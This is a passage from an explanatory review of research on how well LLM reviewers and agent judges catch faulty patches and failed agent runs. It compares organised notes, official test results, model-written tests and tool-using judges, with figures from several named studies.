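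### More notes, more rejections

Guo and colleagues used 32 of the 154 runs to design their method and kept the other 122 for the final test. Nine of the 32 contained omissions. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the six reviewers, accepted all nine when given only the patch. Even with the full transcript, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of omissions.

The team removed one necessary branch of code from each of 15 correct patches. With ordinary organised notes, Llama caught 7% of these faults and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. When the notes also named what was missing, both caught all 15. Accurate criticism can therefore help a weak reviewer, but the team could write it only because they had removed the code themselves.

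Nobody had verified the notes on real patches, and they made reviewers more suspicious of good and bad patches alike. On the 32 design runs, GPT-4.1 with organised notes caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the good ones. When reviewers saw only the patch, they rejected almost no good patches.

The next table compares organised notes with official test results on the 122 runs kept for the final test, of which 90 were faulty and 32 were good.

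| Reviewer | Notes: faulty runs caught | Notes: good runs rejected | Official results: faulty runs caught | Official results: good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

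With only the notes, every reviewer rejected good and faulty runs at similar rates. The largest difference was 10 percentage points, and Llama rejected good runs slightly more often than faulty ones. With official results, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 judged all 122 runs correctly. Model size made no consistent difference, and with official results the 8B model outperformed the 235B one.

### How much the official results give away

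A reviewer who sees the official test results nearly has the answer. Guo and colleagues use the same tests to decide which patches are good, and they tell the reviewer in the prompt to treat the results as decisive, so a reviewer can get a perfect score by repeating the results. The experiment shows what weak models could do with a reliable check. Guo and colleagues present it as an upper limit because a reviewer of new work wouldn't have these tests.

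Some reviewers still made mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B rejected almost half of the good patches. The evidence it received also included the unchecked warnings, because it had done better with them on the design runs. Llama rejected one correct PHP patch for failing the official tests and, in the same answer, quoted the line showing that they had passed. It apparently confused the old faulty behaviour described in the bug report with the new result. In a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama rejected 10 despite having official results.

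Guo and colleagues conclude that a simple program should act on a clear test result without asking a small model to interpret it. The same applies to runs that changed no code, because a program can detect an empty patch every time. When shown only the patch, Llama accepted 64 of 137 such runs, and GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" on 126.

### Writing the checks automatically

To find out how much of this could work without official tests, the team built a review system that tries simple checks first:

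1. If the agent changed no code, the system rejects the run.
2. If a program that inspects the code without running it finds an error caused by the patch, the system rejects the patch.
3. A model reads the bug report and the patch and writes a test. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the unpatched project because the requested behaviour is missing. It then accepts a patch that passes the test and rejects one that fails.
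4. If none of these steps settles the matter, Llama 3.1 8B reads the evidence and votes five times. It can also answer "uncertain".

Another Django problem shows how the third step should work. Some uploaded files got permissions of 600, which let only their owner read them, when the default should have been 644. The model wrote a test that saved a temporary file and checked its permissions. The test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, so the system correctly accepted the patch.

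On 121 of the runs kept for the final test, the system caught 76% of the faulty patches but also rejected 66% of the good ones. On 59 runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it caught 80% of the faulty patches and rejected 67% of the good ones. The published rates for the 121 runs imply that the system accepted only 19 patches, 15 of them faulty. A third of its decisions were wrong, whereas rejecting every patch would have been wrong in only 26% of cases.

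Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections. The automatic steps settled only 36 of the 121 runs, and Llama judged the other 85. A better reviewer would probably reject far fewer good patches, since the Claude 5.5 models in Shen and colleagues' study rejected 9% of the good patches they reviewed. However, those models could run code, and their patches were different. The two-thirds figure therefore applies to this system with its small reviewer, and other systems with automatic tests may do better.

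But the tests were weak too. Only 30% of the patches that passed a model-written test were correct, about the same share as among all runs that changed code. Of the patches that failed such a test, 82% were faulty. These two figures come from no more than 22 runs, so they are rough.

One faulty patch passed because the test covered only part of what the bug report required. Other tests were too strict and failed even the official fix. Rerunning 18 failed tests in a more faithful copy of the projects' software didn't help, because the tests themselves were flawed.

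### Why a passed test may tell a reviewer little

Farrag mentions a study by Zhan and colleagues, *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (2026), in which telling two LLM judges that all tests had passed did not significantly affect their judgements. This could be consistent with Guo and colleagues' results with official tests, despite the apparent contradiction, because tests differ in how much they reveal.

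Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are good, and a test passes 95% of the good patches. If it also passes 20% of the bad ones, a patch that passes has a 67% chance of being good:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.67

If the test instead passes 90% of the bad patches, the chance is only 31%, and a sensible judge should barely change its mind. So judges that ignore a passed test may be making a mistake, or they may be right that the test is weak. Either could explain Zhan and colleagues' result, or the judges may have doubted a bare statement that the tests had passed.

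Older benchmarks for model-written tests check whether a test fails on the faulty program and passes on one known correct fix, so they don't measure this difference. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also measures how often tests accept other correct patches and how often they reject wrong ones. It covers 619 tasks, with patches from a range of coding agents.

A few informative tests can be enough to tell which of two programs is better. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), a judge made this choice from a task description and the results of two or three tests on average. It was right 86% of the time without seeing either program and 85% when it could also read the code. Choosing between two programs is easier than deciding whether to accept one, because the judge can look for a test on which they differ.

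An incomplete check can also distract a judge from evidence it would otherwise use. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges used an incomplete record to help decide whether documents were up to date. They missed faults they had caught from the documents' text alone. Warning three of the four judges that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as less authoritative, restored most of those catches but also the false alarms. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the text, without weighing the two case by case. The experiment was small, with 24 pairs of documents for each way of presenting the record.

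### Letting the judge inspect the work

A judge could also choose its own checks. Zhuge and colleagues (2025) introduced this idea as "Agent-as-a-Judge", in which the judge is an agent with tools. According to *AJ-Bench*, early tests of how well such judges agree with people were small and mostly about code. *AJ-Bench* covers more kinds of work, with 516 runs on 155 tasks in which agents searched the web, edited files and databases, and used office software.

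For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers restore the final state by repeating the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. The judge can then open the files, query the database or look at the screen. For the search tasks, it can look up the agent's claims on the web. The table shows each judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
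|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.75 | not tested |

Tools raised the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, the two models the researchers could afford to test this way, by about 0.13 each. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, but GPT-5-mini didn't.

An F1 score of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks, because if half the runs are successful, a judge that accepts every run scores 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). On the database tasks, where the runs were roughly balanced, GPT-5-mini scored 0.66 without tools and 0.67 with them. This was surprising, because a judge should be able to check a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved somewhat more on these tasks, from 0.66 to 0.73. The largest improvement was on presentations, where GPT-5-mini went from 0.45 to 0.76.

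A judge that can query a database still needs to know which queries to make and what the result should be. More rounds of inspection raised DeepSeek's scores, mainly when the judge had been limited to very few, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 0.72 with low reasoning effort, 0.76 with medium and 0.74 with high. Giving judges both a screenshot and a text outline of the screen helped on spreadsheets but not on text documents.

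The restored environment is also a copy. It shows what the agent's actions normally produce, so it might not reproduce a one-off failure such as a dropped payment. The judge would have to query the original system to find that kind of failure.

### What the help costs

A critique takes one more call to a strong model, and Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that rebuttals aren't worth the extra calls. A check can take far less effort than a critique or far more. Looking up one refund is very quick once a developer has built the query, and sometimes the customer can do the checking, as in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where false successes were rare. Testing a patched Linux kernel takes far longer, and a laboratory procedure can take weeks. *AJ-Bench* needed a separate cloud machine to restore each office run.

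Guo and colleagues don't claim that their system saves money. It didn't call the reviewer on 36 of the 121 runs, but it also had to write and run tests, and their count of model calls leaves out test writing.

### When no check exists

A test can't settle whether code is easy to maintain or whether a research plan is promising. For questions like these, a reviewer may have to rely on arguments and written standards. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could break such a question into smaller claims that a judge can assess, such as whether an experiment has a confounding factor, but they haven't tested this.

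Written standards make reviewers more consistent. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025) found that developers who assessed patches independently agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.31. Their agreement rose substantially when they all used the same list of requirements for each fix. Consistent reviewers can still be wrong, because if the list omits a requirement, everyone who relies on it may miss the same fault. But in CoworkerBench, a judge with specific checks caught many faults that other models had noticed but still approved.

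A reviewer can also decline to decide, so Guo and colleagues allow "uncertain" as a verdict and report how often reviewers use it. An "uncertain" verdict prevents some mistakes but leaves work for someone else. Given only organised notes, GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" on 40 of the 61 correct patches in the separate set, so a developer who relied on it would still have to review about two-thirds of them.
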